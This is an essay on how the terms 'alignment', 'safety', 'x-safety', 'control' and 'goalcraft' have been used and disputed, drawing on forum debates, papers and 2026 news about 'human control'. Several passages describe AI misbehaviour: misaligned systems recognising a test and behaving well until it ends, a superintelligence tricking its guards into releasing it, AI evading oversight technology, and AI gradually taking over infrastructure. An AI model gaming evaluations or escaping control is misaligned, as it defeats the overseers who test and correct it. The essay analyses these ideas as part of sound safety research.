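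One reader praised this argument but restated it as a different one, that small gains in alignment may not bring perfect alignment much closer. That could also be true, but Krueger's argument would hold even if every small gain did bring perfect alignment closer, because people might not survive long enough to reach it.

He also doubted that perfect intent alignment would be enough. If everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow, he wrote, "the world might end by noon". In the talk he explained that people would start to exploit flaws in laws and institutions that nobody is clever enough to exploit now. In another version, only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wakes up that much smarter. The first scenario resembles AI that serves its users, which might lead to something like anarchy, while the second resembles AI that serves its developer, which would concentrate power among very few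 people.

The thought experiment works because nobody needs to align people with themselves, so misalignment can't explain whatever goes wrong. It is weaker as a forecast, because people that clever might also be very good at foreseeing disasters and making agreements, and because much of the danger comes from the change being sudden. Krueger allowed that people might adapt if the change were smooth enough.

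A later comment by Krueger describes a more ordinary route to disaster. An AI that is easy to align with its owner's intentions might tell the owner that it can build a successor, but that the successor has only a 90% chance of being aligned. The AI has done nothing wrong by saying so, but an owner who fears falling behind a competitor might accept. After five such successors, the chance that all were aligned would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

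Hardly anybody disputes that governance can also reduce the risk, but Krueger was pessimistic about whether governments would do enough. He pointed out that the world had not solved climate change despite roughly 40 years of scientific agreement, and that scientists did not yet agree about AI. He still thought people might have to do without AI to a significant extent for a long time. In a separate exchange with him, Byrnes accepted that never building AGI was an option in principle, but thought people could at best delay it, and believed that Krueger agreed. Byrnes also thought alignment was obviously not enough, but that somebody would still have to work out how to align AGI if people were going to build it eventually.

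### Assurance

Krueger's last reason, which he added after publishing the note, was that technical work other than alignment can also make people safer. His example was assurance, which means justified confidence that a system is aligned or safe. A researcher might, for example, look for ways to check whether an AI's values are close enough to a person's. Such a check can change what people do with the AI without changing its values.

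Suppose a company has 100 AI systems, of which 80 are aligned. It tests them all, and 95% of the aligned systems (76) and 30% of the misaligned ones (6) pass. If the company deploys only those 82, about 93% of its deployed systems are aligned instead of 80%, although no system has improved. If it also deploys the systems that failed, the share stays at 80%.

A bad test can do harm. If the misaligned systems recognise the test and behave well until it is over, all 20 pass, and only 76 of the 96 systems that pass are aligned. That share, about 79%, is slightly lower than it would be without the test, but the company now feels confident.

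Assurance can also be slow and expensive. In his talk, Krueger objected to the phrase "alignment tax", researchers' term for the extra cost of making an AI aligned, because it suggests that a company can pay the tax and then have an aligned system. Many of the costs he expected to last came from finding out whether a system is safe. An AI might take milliseconds to make a decision that an organisation would discuss for weeks, so keeping people involved could become an enormous disadvantage.

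This is probably the most useful of the four reasons, because it separates two kinds of technical work that people had grouped under one word. The early definitions of alignment describe what an AI is like or what it brings about, but none of them includes a way to tell whether an AI meets the definition.

### The argument over the original meaning

The note was about future usage, but much of the discussion under it was about who had used the word "alignment" first. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, wanted to keep the broad meaning, in which alignment is the whole subject of making advanced AI produce good outcomes. He cited Yudkowsky's definition on Arbital and Christiano's broad wording from 2017. He blamed most of the confusion on Christiano's later, narrower use of the word, which he thought was probably unintentional.

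Wei Dai had a better reason than precedence, which he had given in an earlier discussion with Christiano. He worried that the narrow definition moves important problems out of "alignment" and into mere competence, where people may take them less seriously. For example, an AI with good intentions might accidentally corrupt people's values. It might give them power faster than their moral judgment could develop, invent entertainment they couldn't resist, or sincerely offer them a philosophical argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. When Wei Dai used the narrow definition, he felt he was agreeing with Christiano about which problems came first.

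Christiano called the broad definition "extremely bad" because almost everyone who works on AI believes that their work helps it produce good outcomes, and so would count as working on alignment. The definition covers AI ethics, or making AI more capable, if either helps. It also covers making AI better at politics so that it doesn't start a war by accident, though he thought very few people would have called that value alignment. He added that people who use the word so broadly can't complain when its meaning drifts. In his experience, those who argued about the definition, including Yudkowsky, usually wanted a narrower one.

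Christiano has the better argument. Anyone who objects to a company calling its chatbot's good manners "alignment" needs a definition that excludes good manners, and "whatever produces good outcomes" doesn't exclude them. But the broad idea still needs a name. One person involved in MIRI's original choice of "alignment" has argued elsewhere that if no word existed for AI turning out well, it would be very important to invent one, because researchers may otherwise aim at a neat technical goal and lose sight of the outcome. This person had given up on getting everyone to use "alignment" the same way, and only asked people to say whether they meant "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" when it mattered.

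Wei Dai suggested avoiding "AI alignment" when the risk of confusion was too great and saying something like "AI x-safety" instead. He and Krueger disagreed about "AI alignment" but could both use the new term. Wei Dai did see a problem with it, because "existential" also covers futures in which humanity survives but loses most of its potential.

### Would any name last?

Another commenter thought that "AI existential safety" was too easy to shorten to "AI safety", which in practice often meant self-driving cars. In online and local communities, "safety" also meant things like preventing harassment. The commenter had no good short phrase to suggest but would have liked to rename the Alignment Forum after "AIdontkilleveryoneism", or something easier to say. The forum would still publish alignment research, but only as far as it helped keep AI from killing everyone.

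Dan H, a machine-learning researcher, replied that the remark about cars was out of date, because researchers at leading laboratories now rarely worked on them. He didn't think the association with cars had been so bad anyway, since self-driving cars and powerful AI both have to be extremely reliable. His main point was that no choice of word would solve the problem. People in industry were already using "alignment" for training a model to be more knowledgeable or to please its users. He argued that anyone who wanted a mainstream word that reliably meant catastrophic risk would first have to make that idea mainstream, and should expect people to dilute the word's meaning for some time.

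Krueger agreed that this could happen even to "catastrophic risk", which people might apply to dozens of deaths instead of millions. He thought it was less likely to happen to "existential risk", but still possible.

He proposed that researchers say what kind of technical work they do, and use "existential safety" only for the problem that motivates them. He didn't think anyone could yet clearly define which technical research counts as work on existential safety, and he wanted people to argue openly about which work helps. This rule is sensible because it lets two people share a concern without agreeing that each other's research is useful. It also means that funders can't use the term "x-safety" to decide which research to pay for.

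### Byrnes's three labels

Byrnes had been using "AGI safety" for the problem of getting AI to do what people want, and "AGI alignment" for the problem of getting it to try to do so. He called the larger aim "Safe & Beneficial AGI", "avoiding AGI x-risk", or "getting to an awesome post-AGI utopia". He hadn't been using "AI existential safety" but thought it was a reasonable name for that aim.

He pointed out that his use of "AGI safety" has an odd consequence. If an evil person tells an AGI to kill everyone and it obeys, that counts as a success for safety. He defended this by comparing it to nuclear weapons safety, which covers preventing accidents but not deliberate, authorised launches, even though those are also dangerous.

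In *Branding*, Byrnes says he likes the word "safety" because engineers, politicians and military leaders already understand and value it, while people who hear "AI alignment" for the first time don't know what it means. He adds that "safety" also includes work that isn't exactly alignment, such as keeping an AI in a secure box or limiting it to one task. The show notes to Brain Inspired's *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (2022) also describe safety as a broad category that includes alignment.

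Byrnes also defined alignment a little differently from Christiano. He called an AGI aligned if its motives were the ones its designers intended. If they intentionally built one that just wants to design a better solar cell, it wouldn't share anybody's values or be trying to please a supervisor. Byrnes still wanted to call it aligned, because he thought it was an open question what an AGI ought to want.

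The four cases come out as follows, assuming that the designers meant their systems to obey their owners:

| Case | Has AGI safety succeeded? | Has AGI alignment succeeded? | Is it Safe & Beneficial AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coup | Yes | Yes | No |
| The contained system | Yes | No | No, though it does no harm |
| The competing companies | Yes | Yes | No |
| The poor future | Yes | Yes | No |

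Safety counts as a success in every case, which an outsider would find very strange. The labels separate accidents from everything else, which suits Byrnes because he mostly studies accidents. They are less helpful for the larger aim of avoiding existential risk and reaching a utopia, which he treats as roughly the same thing, though a world that never built AGI would avoid the risk from it without getting the utopia.

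### How "alignment" became a product term

Krueger returned to the subject in two essays in 2026. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, he explains how language models changed the meaning of "alignment". OpenAI had trained GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, only to predict the next piece of internet text, so it didn't follow instructions. A clever user could still get it to translate "apple" into French by writing a list that paired "strawberry" with "fraise" and "orange" with "orange", and ended with "apple" and a blank. GPT-3 would probably continue with "pomme". The model already had the ability to translate, and alignment techniques taught it to act as if it wanted to use that ability when asked, which meant that anyone could use it.

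Researchers who had dismissed alignment as nonsense now needed it for their products. They began to use the word for getting language models to do what people want, a meaning Krueger had called too broad in 2023. This history is the best evidence for his ditch of danger, since a modest amount of alignment created a great deal of demand, but we can't tell from it whether the overall risk went up.

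The essay is mainly about what people wrongly infer from the word. Krueger argues that when a company calls its model aligned, it means that, to the company, the model seems aligned. Developers train a model by trial and error, much as one trains a dog with treats, rather than writing goals into it, so it is hard to tell what goals the model has. He thinks assurance may be much harder than alignment, and that companies are unwilling, and probably unable, to justify their claims.

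Alignment is also a matter of degree, although "aligned" sounds like a yes-or-no property. Every existing model sometimes misbehaves, and Krueger says nobody knows how aligned is aligned enough. The answer must depend partly on what the AI can do. In an earlier comment, Krueger suggested that the same AI might be safe as a chatbot but not as a robot, because a robot has many more ways to act on any difference between its values and ours. If each action open to an AI has a 1% chance of being one that it likes and people would hate, the chance that at least one of ten actions is like this is about 10%. With 500 actions, it is over 99%.

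Intent alignment and value alignment differ in a similar way. A translation app only has to translate when somebody asks. An agent that acts on its own guesses about what its owner would want next needs to share the owner's values much more closely. Krueger expects such agents to become popular even if nobody can show that they are trustworthy, because waiting for instructions is slow. People may therefore hear that a model is "pretty aligned", which is true when it is used as a tool, and trust it as an agent.

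He lists two more mistakes. One is to assume that today's techniques will work on superintelligent AI, which may be able to trick its testers and may have been designed by other AI systems. The other is to assume that solving alignment would prevent every catastrophe. AI might still serve institutions that don't care about people, a danger he and his co-authors call gradual disempowerment.

Krueger concludes that all these confusions make the situation look better than it is. That seems right for the ones he lists, since each makes it easy to mistake good news about a narrow question for good news about a wider one. But the word "alignment" can also make the situation look worse than it is. Somebody who hears that alignment is unsolved might think chatbots can't follow simple instructions, and then stop listening when the chatbots follow them very well.

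### "Safety" and "alignment" change places

Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the name for technical work on existential risk, and was more specific to that risk. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* had favored "alignment" because it kept existential risk separate from the ethical and security concerns that "AI safety" had come to include, but reported this preference only among people from one online community.

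By 2026, "alignment" had become respectable because companies needed alignment to sell chatbots. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger quotes a researcher who told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. People were again using "AI safety" as shorthand for x-safety, though it also covered a larger set of concerns.

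Krueger says the Trump administration and technology interests associated the word "safety" with "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. Early safety work on language models had often dealt with racial and gender bias, which made the association easier to draw. Some organisations started saying "AI security" instead.

### How far "x-safety" spread

The short form, "AI x-safety", has not spread far beyond Krueger and other people who write on the same few forums, and the Future of Life Institute keeps to "AI existential safety". *Don't call it AI alignment* quotes Bensinger, who called "AGI existential safety" the most popular fairly unambiguous term for making the arrival of AGI go well and was happy to use it until somebody found a better one. In another forum discussion, a commenter wished for a standard name for all work on reducing existential risk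 from AI, including policy and lobbying, so that "alignment" could mean something narrower. The commenter didn't mention "AI x-safety", which already had that broader meaning.

The term "AI x-safety" works well in technical arguments, where everyone knows that the "x" stands for "existential", but it needs explaining elsewhere. Krueger seems to accept this, since he uses "AI x-safety" within his 2026 essays to avoid confusion but plain "safety" in both titles.

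## "Control" as something different from alignment

Researchers have used the word "control" in two ways. In the older usage, aligning an AI is one part of controlling it. In the newer one, control is what people rely on when they can't be sure an AI is aligned.

### Bostrom's control problem

The older meaning comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses how the builders of a superintelligent AI could keep it from causing a catastrophe. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to the book's ninth chapter, divides this control problem into two principal-agent problems, one between developers and their AI and one between a project's sponsor and its employees. If an engineer secretly trained the AI to obey only them, the sponsor would lose control even though the AI worked as the engineer intended.

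Bostrom thought developers could not rely on watching how an AI behaves, so he looked for other ways to control it. Capability control limits what the AI can do, for example by denying it internet access or robotic arms. The aim, as *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) explains, is an AI that cannot threaten people whatever its motives are. Motivation selection shapes what the AI wants. *Motivation selection method* lists four versions of it, which in plain words are:

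- direct specification, or writing down the AI's goals or rules;
- domesticity, or giving the AI modest ambitions;
- indirect normativity, or giving it a procedure for working out what to value;
- augmentation, or starting with a mind that already has decent motives and making it more intelligent.

According to a summary of the book from IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, developers would have to act before the AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might have a decisive advantage over everyone else. Bostrom expected capability control to help mainly in the early stages. In a press report reposted in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he said nobody could expect to keep a superintelligent genie "locked up in its bottle forever, or even for a short time", because it might trick its guards into letting it out.

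Motivation selection is close to what researchers now call alignment. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* records that Wikipedia's editors treated the two as the same thing in April 2020, when they renamed "motivation control" to "alignment". Christiano had already renamed his own work from "control" to "alignment". That left "control" available for capability control, the other half of Bostrom's problem.

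### The newer meaning

In the newer sense, control means that people can constrain or stop an AI system whatever its goals are. Critch and Krueger used the word in a similar sense in 2020, to mean keeping or regaining command after other methods fail. From late 2023, Redwood Research made "AI control" the name of a research field that assumes an AI may be working against its developers.

A paper by David Manheim and Issa Rice defines AI control as technical ways for people to keep the ability to control AI systems or to restrict what those systems can do. It defines AI alignment as aligning systems with human values, which Manheim and Rice explain as getting highly capable systems to produce "all and only the outcomes their creators want". This definition is very demanding because the AI has to succeed as well as try. It also equates human values with the creators' wishes, which would differ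 if the general in the coup had built his own AI.

Yudkowsky complains on Arbital that "control problem" sounds adversarial. This is a fair objection to using the term for the whole subject, but it applies much less to the newer meaning, which is about what to do if an AI might be misaligned. In terms of his rocket analogy, engineers often fit rockets with a device for destroying them in flight, and this doesn't mean they have given up on aiming them.

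### The poll

*Don't call it AI alignment*, a post by Gil on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources), argued that "control" was a better name for the whole technical problem. Gil had run a Twitter poll about an AI aligned exclusively to one moral theory, apparently hedonic total utilitarianism, which says to maximise the total balance of pleasure over pain. Excluding people who only wanted to see the results, about 30% voted Yes and 70% voted No. Gil thought the theory was the most plausible one, and concluded that many of its believers would not want an AI to follow it alone.

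The post estimates that more than a quarter of the mostly hedonic total utilitarians who voted chose No. Gil guessed that over two-thirds of the voters were effective altruists or belonged to the related rationalist community, and noted that 70% of effective altruists called themselves utilitarians in a 2019 survey. That would make about 47% of all voters utilitarians from this group (two-thirds of 70%). Even if every Yes vote came from these utilitarians, about 36% of them (17 of the 47 percentage points) must have voted No.

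But "utilitarian" is a broader label than "hedonic total utilitarian". If only 30% of the voters were hedonic total utilitarians, all of that 30% could have voted Yes. Gil's figure of a quarter is guaranteed only if at least 40% of voters held that theory, and nobody asked them whether they did.

An informal poll like this can show that some people who saw it hold an opinion, but not how common that opinion is, even among effective altruists, because people chose whether to vote and a few well-known accounts had shared the poll with their followers. A survey of 1,000 people in the United States, described in *Aligned with who*, is better evidence of public opinion. It asked which values people should put into AI assistants, government advisers and robots that are smarter than humans. The researchers concluded that the current default way of choosing an AI's values would lead to the outcome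 respondents liked least, and that people might be open to AI aligned to procedures for finding better values.

Neither result is much help in deciding which name to use. Someone who rejects a purely utilitarian AI may want one that follows a different moral theory, or one that simply does what it is asked.

Gil also argued that human values are too disputed and imprecise to serve as a target, and that a general system such as ChatGPT has no single intent to align. In Gil's view, people really need to keep control of their future, so that AI doesn't dominate humanity as humanity dominates other species. The point about disputed values is a good objection to value alignment, but the point about intent is weaker, because an assistant with many tasks can still try to do what its employer wants.

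One commenter agreed with Gil and added that human values had produced war and slavery, so successfully aligning AI with them might not be good. Manheim replied that most of the field disagreed with the post, and quoted the definitions from his paper with Rice. He also quoted Bensinger, who thought "AI alignment" was a good name for the technical side of making AI turn out well, but an imperfect one because it could be confused with Russell's "value alignment" and Christiano's "intent alignment".

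Another commenter asked whether an AGI would be "safe" if it were certain never to conquer humanity but killed thousands of people every year. They suggested using "misalignment" for an AI not doing what it is meant to do, and "safety" for preventing major harm when that happens. Somebody else objected that this distinction was unusual. Safety engineers distinguish preventive barriers, which make an accident less likely, from protective barriers, which reduce the damage, and they count both as safety. In these terms, control is mostly a protective barrier if the accident is an AI acting on bad goals.

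### Four routes to survival

Philosophers have distinguished control from alignment more clearly. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from a two-step argument: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either step is wrong. The paper describes four ways humanity could survive and treats them as layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails.

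Their sample estimates include one for an imagined "alignment fan":

| Route | Why humanity survives | Chance of success if the earlier routes fail | Chance that all routes so far have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. | 10% | 90% |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research. | 20% | 72% |
| Alignment | The AI's goals keep it from destroying humanity. | 50% | 36% |
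| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable AI that has destructive goals. | 40% | 21.6% |

Oversight is control in the newer sense. On these numbers, it lowers the chance of destruction from 36% to 21.6% without changing any AI's goals. The 40% is the chance that oversight works on powerful AI that people have already failed to align, so confidence in controlling well-behaved AI does not justify a high number.

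Cappelen and colleagues use "alignment" in an unusually weak sense. An AI that cares only about obscure mathematics and ignores people counts as aligned, and so does one that rules the Earth and keeps humans in a kind of wildlife refuge, though neither is trying to do what anyone wants. They also don't count AI taking political control as an existential catastrophe if it leaves people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Humanity can therefore survive, by their definition, after losing what almost everyone else would call control.

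They are pessimistic about oversight because the people and shutdown switches it depends on can fail, and small risks add up. They consider a period of a few thousand years. Keeping the total risk below 5% over 3,000 years would require an average annual risk of less than about 1 in 58,000. Developers would also be tempted to use any success as a reason to build something more powerful.

The routes can conflict. Trying to control an AI may give it a reason to fight people it would otherwise have ignored. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that someone who hopes for alignment should consider treating AI systems as partners and giving them rights, while someone who relies on oversight should invest in detecting and disabling them.

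Oversight could also make a ban less likely. In one example, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody sees a reason to halt the research. In 2040, a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They admit that this cost is hard to estimate, and they don't conclude that people should let every accident happen. A well-publicised near miss might persuade governments too.

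### Safety guarantees instead of alignment

In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) complained that people were confusing safety with alignment, which the paper described as a set of techniques. They wanted safety guarantees, and thought alignment was a poor way to get them because people disagree so much about values that alignment has no well-defined target.

Kornai and colleagues proposed relying on an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Roughly, anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being to do so, and so must claim a right to them. To be consistent, they must also grant the same right to everyone else who acts for a purpose. If the argument works, it binds an AI as much as a person, and a more rational AI should understand it better. Other researchers had already formalised the argument in a theorem prover, a program that checks each step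 of a proof. Kornai and colleagues planned to develop ethical AI in a closed environment where it could only prove theorems.

A checked proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, but an AI might reject a premise, or accept the conclusion and act against it. Kornai and colleagues called the second difficulty the cheesecake problem, after people who eat another slice even though they know they shouldn't.

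They argued that a developing AI gets better at escaping external constraints, so safety has to come from something that grows stronger along with the AI. Despite the title, this is not a case for control, and Bostrom would presumably have called their plan motivation selection. "Without alignment" here means without alignment to human values.

They also objected to treating AI as a slave, which they considered unethical and dangerous. A commenter on *Superintelligence 14* applied that objection to control in particular, asking: if it is wrong to create a being that wants to serve, isn't it worse to create one that doesn't want to and force it? Anyone who thinks AI systems may have interests of their own has some reason to prefer alignment to control.

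### Who has control, and of what

The newer meaning of "control" is useful for describing the laboratory's contained system, which is harmless but, judged by alignment alone, a failure. It is also useful for describing the opposite case, an AI devoted to its owner that nobody, including the owner, could stop. And people can agree that an AI should have an off switch without first agreeing on ethics.

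People can still use an AI they control for bad ends, as the general does. In the poor future, people control their AI completely and use it to preserve their prejudices.

It also matters what people control. In the case of the competing companies, people still control each system, but they have lost control of humanity's future, which was what Gil cared about.

### "Human control" in 2026

Politicians use the phrase "human control" without saying which of these they mean. When China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Donald Trump at the White House on 24 September, China's official account said that AI "must be kept under human control", according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Hours earlier, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

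Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The state news agency attributed the phrase to Xi alone, and reported that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", his name for AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted Xi's position with Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

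The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how this would work. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", since an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on an AI's advice is involved in every decision but may not control any of them.

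Companies use similar language. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models on 14 September 2026. The draft aims to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). THE Journal reported that it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires models to accept being shut down. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) presents the draft as a sign of growing concern across the industry.

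A code like this is closer to Bostrom's meaning of control than to the newer one. It describes how a model should behave, and a rule that models must accept shutdown protects people only if the model follows it. Control in the newer sense would have to work even if the model ignored the code.

Microsoft's use of the phrase predates the draft. In July 2023, the company promised to keep its high-risk models "within human control" (Microsoft, 2023). Another Microsoft policy paper derived the same requirement from accountability, which meant that people must be able to oversee machines effectively and that those who design and operate the machines must answer to everyone else. Among the uses of "human control" discussed here, only this one clearly rules out the general's coup.

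## Terms for good outcomes beyond survival, 2023–2026

If an AI system does whatever people ask, somebody still has to decide what to ask for. A forum post from 2023, *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term*, complained that researchers had no word for this part of the problem, and proposed a pair of terms:

- *Aimability* means making AI systems that do what their creator, owner or user intends, whether that is good or bad.
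- *Goalcraft* means working out which goals for AI systems would lead to the best outcomes.

Aimability is close to intent alignment, except that an aimable AI has to do what people intend, not just try to. The general's AI system in the coup is perfectly aimable, and the outcome was bad because of the goal.

The post's author had run Twitter polls in which people split about evenly over whether "alignment" meant aimable AI or good AI. The post argued that almost all technical work on alignment was work on aimability, and that the missing word helped to keep it that way. A researcher can show that a model follows instructions better than it did last year and publish the result, but nobody has a similar measure of whether a goal is worth pursuing. The post compares this to putting car engine designers and satellite navigation programmers in a single academic field, when drivers need both but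 engines can be designed without knowing where the car will go.

The post traces the neglect of goals to Yudkowsky, who discouraged early discussion of what the world should be like after superintelligence because he expected people to waste their time arguing about politics. According to the post, this was probably right at the time, but it now risked leaving the choice of goals to whoever was unscrupulous enough to make it. Yudkowsky also produced the best-known piece of goalcraft, "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and then combine their wishes fairly.

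### Objections to "goalcraft"

Some commenters thought the field already had terms for this distinction, since "inner alignment" often means getting an AI to adopt any chosen objective and "outer alignment" means choosing the right one. Another commenter liked the distinction but was confident that serious people would never say "goalcraft" because it sounded like something from a fantasy novel.

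A more substantial objection was that aiming an AI and choosing its goals are two stages of one job. People could first aim a limited AI at a few concrete tasks that would stop anyone from building a dangerous one, then take their time deciding what goals AI should have. One reply was that stopping everyone else this way means imposing one group's will on the world by force. If so, the supposedly neutral first stage already includes an enormous decision about what AI is for.

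Another commenter expected whoever builds AGI to want an AI that does what they mean, not one that follows a theory of human flourishing. When asked what the builders would tell it to do, the commenter agreed that this was the important question and hoped that helping others would become so cheap that even slightly decent people would do a lot of it. A different forum post predicted that people who solved alignment would mostly use AI to increase their own consumption.

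One reader of the post proposed distinguishing "technical" from "game-theoretic" alignment instead. The second term is based on the premise that people have competing visions of society and that AI regulation won't settle them. It fits the example of the thousand competing companies better than "goalcraft" does, because the result can be bad even if no single company's goal is. But the same reader called market competition the ultimate insurance against extremists choosing AI's goals, whereas competition causes the bad result in the example.

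The terms "aimability" and "goalcraft" may not cover everything people mean by alignment. *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* lists six problems that people call the alignment problem, including preventing takeover by AI agents, making an AI's reasoning intelligible, ensuring that AI leads to good long-term outcomes for society, and making sure that AI strengthens people's ability to act for themselves. Neither term clearly covers the last of these, since an AI might pursue an excellent goal while leaving people with nothing to do.

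### Nielsen on alignment as a subsidiary goal

Michael Nielsen, a physicist known for his work on quantum computing, doubted that making AI aimable was even a step in the right direction. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, a talk dated 14 April, argued that the main danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would confer, whether people or machines wield that power. His argument runs roughly as follows:

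1. A deep understanding of nature brings benefits and dangers together. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and also helped lead to nuclear weapons.
2. There may be a "recipe for ruin", meaning a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity. Nobody knows of one yet.
3. If such a recipe exists, ASI could find it much sooner than people would, and put it within reach of people with little expertise.
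4. An aligned AI may refuse to help, but other people will build or modify one that doesn't refuse.
5. Alignment makes AI more attractive to customers and governments, so it brings ASI closer before institutions are ready.

Nielsen supported the claim about refusals by citing researchers who spent only a few hundred dollars altering an openly available model so that it gave far more help with dangerous viruses. He supported the claim about speed with the example of ChatGPT. Christiano's method of training AI on human feedback made chatbots polite enough to sell, and their success helped start an expensive race.

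Krueger's "ditch of danger" also depends on alignment increasing demand, but in his version people become safe again if alignment gets good enough. In Nielsen's they may not, because rival armies could each have a perfectly aligned ASI and still destroy each other.

Nielsen therefore called alignment a subsidiary goal. A swimmer with weak arms who hopes to reach the Olympics should strengthen them, but one who thinks of nothing else will end up a poor swimmer with strong arms. He also argued that safety is a property of a system in a particular environment, never of the system alone. Designing a safe match, for example, would not make the world safe from fire. Anyone can start a fire for nothing, but in 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire.

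He advised people to work on governance, on slowing AI down, or on defences outside the AI companies, because the companies would pay for alignment anyway. He believed that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, and added that he desperately hoped he was wrong.

One reader replied that people could tell an aligned AI not to develop any technology that human institutions can't keep up with. People have sometimes foreseen the dangers of a technology early. For example, scientists publicly gave up work towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise, before anyone had made one. A superintelligent AI should be at least as good at foreseeing such dangers.

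This is a good answer for one AI system, but it only works if everyone else gives the same instruction. If 20 organisations had ASI, and each independently had a 95% chance of keeping the restriction, the chance that all of them would keep it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The answer works much better if a single AI ends up dominating the world. Byrnes raised this possibility with Nielsen and said that alignment really would be the goal in that case. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal, and that plenty of people would always be paid to work on it.

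The reader who had suggested this restriction also pointed out that AI might kill everyone without any recipe for ruin. Ordinary robots could gradually take over the infrastructure that people depend on and then all stop cooperating at once, which alignment would prevent. The weight Nielsen's conclusion deserves depends largely on whether a recipe for ruin exists, and he acknowledged that nobody can currently show this either way. He thought it likely that one exists, while an acquaintance he greatly respected thought it extremely unlikely.

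### What a solution to alignment would leave unsolved

A LessWrong post, written for readers who expected human-level AI within a few years, describes the obstacles to a good outcome that would remain if researchers solved alignment tomorrow. Companies in a race may not stop to use the solution. If they do use it, the first to have advanced AI might gain permanent military, economic and political dominance. Even if the winner chooses not to dominate anyone, people will have little bargaining power once AI does all the work.

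The usual proposal for that last problem is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The post asks why a government would keep paying people who offer it nothing in return, and why the United States would share its wealth with people in Russia or China. It also notes that the industrial revolution took about 60 years, while this change might take three. A footnote lists several other problems, including what people will live for and how they should treat AI systems that may have feelings.

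One reader objected that an AI aligned with human values would look after everybody, so the economic problem would disappear. The post's author replied that "alignment" there meant doing what an AI's creators intend. The reader then realised and acknowledged that they had been using the word in one sense when discussing the race and in another when discussing the economy.

### Gradual disempowerment

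The economic problem is part of what Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, call "gradual disempowerment" in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well mainly because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for human labour has long taken about 60% of GDP. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work.

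Governments similarly need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Culture depends on people too. A harmful ideology can spread for a while, but the need for living followers has usually limited it. If AI systems could spread the ideology among themselves, it could do more damage to people without dying out.

Competition can end this dependence without any AI rebelling, as in the case of the thousand companies. Countries will also hand decisions to AI for fear of falling behind their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that society can drift away from what people want even while each AI system successfully pursues the goal it was given. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

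Suppose workers supply 80 of every 100 dollars a government collects in tax. A general strike would be ruinous, so the government has a strong reason to negotiate. If AI companies later supply 95 of every 100 dollars, the same strike would put at most five at risk. People might then keep the legal right to vote, but the government would have less reason to respect it.

Obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens, people can eat, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe milder and more severe versions of the result, which they call relative and absolute disempowerment:

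| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | People may be richer than today, but AI systems direct most economic activity. | AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities. |
| **Culture** | Human art thrives at the margins of a culture that AI mostly shapes. | People become a resource in cultural battles they can hardly understand. |
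| **State** | People still vote and crime is low, but politicians rely on AI to tell them what the law is. | The state treats its citizens as a nuisance to manage. |

"Alignment" in Christiano's sense doesn't describe what has gone wrong in any of these cases, because every AI system may be trying to do what its operator wants. Kulveit and colleagues instead apply the word to whole societies. They define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, so they can call an economy or a state misaligned. This is clear enough within their paper, but it adds another meaning to a word that already has too many.

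"Notkilleveryoneism" doesn't fit either. Relative disempowerment kills nobody, and many people might enjoy it. The paper says the process could end in extinction, so the word covers a possible last stage, but by then people would long ago have lost the power to do anything about it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one describe changes that reinforce one another but hardly any that counteract them, although people have often resisted new technologies or changed how others used them. Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause by expecting very advanced AI, whether or not it arrives, much as a bank can fail because its customers believe it is about to.

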